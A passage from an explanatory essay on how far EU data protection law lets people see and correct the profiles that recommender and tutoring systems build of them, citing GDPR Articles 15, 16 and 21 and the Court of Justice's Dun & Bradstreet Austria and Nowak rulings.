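A user who opts out to correct one mistaken interest, such as reality TV, would also lose correct ones, such as painting, along with everything else the system has learned. But opting out also affects the parts of the user model that no profile page displays, which editing a list of labels may not do.

### Seeing and correcting personal data

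The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main law on personal data, comes closer to scrutability. It gives people the right to get a copy of their data (Article 15) and to have inaccurate data corrected (Article 16), which gives some legal force to Kay's view that learners are entitled to see their models. European data protection authorities advise that the right to correction covers both the profile a company has inferred and the data used to infer it. In principle, an Instagram user in the EU can therefore ask about inferred interests that don't appear in Your Algorithm, and dispute them.

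The right to an explanation is narrower. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. This covers the refusal of a loan but usually not the recommendation of a video. It might cover an educational system's decision about whether a student can take a course.

In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what such an explanation must contain, in a case involving the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to know which of her personal data the company had used and how, in a form she could understand, so a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that the company could explain how far different data would have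 changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The explanation also had to describe the procedure actually applied, rather than give a merely plausible justification.

The right to correction depends on what the data are supposed to record. In the *Nowak* case of 2017, a trainee accountant in Ireland wanted access to an exam he had failed. The Court of Justice ruled that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, but that the right to correction didn't let him change wrong answers, because they accurately recorded what he knew at the time. He could have asked for a correction if someone had mixed up the exam papers. By the same logic, a student could object if a tutoring system counted a brother's answers as the student's, but couldn't demand that it delete the student's own mistakes.

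A video platform may accurately record what a user watched but infer the wrong interest from it, as with the 41% of rejected interests in Meta's survey. The user has a good case for correcting the interest, but a weaker one for changing the viewing record. Neither law specifies how much a correction must change later recommendations, so a company could correct the interest and keep recommending much the same videos from the viewing record. Users can also object to the profiling itself under Article 21, or switch to the unprofiled feed.
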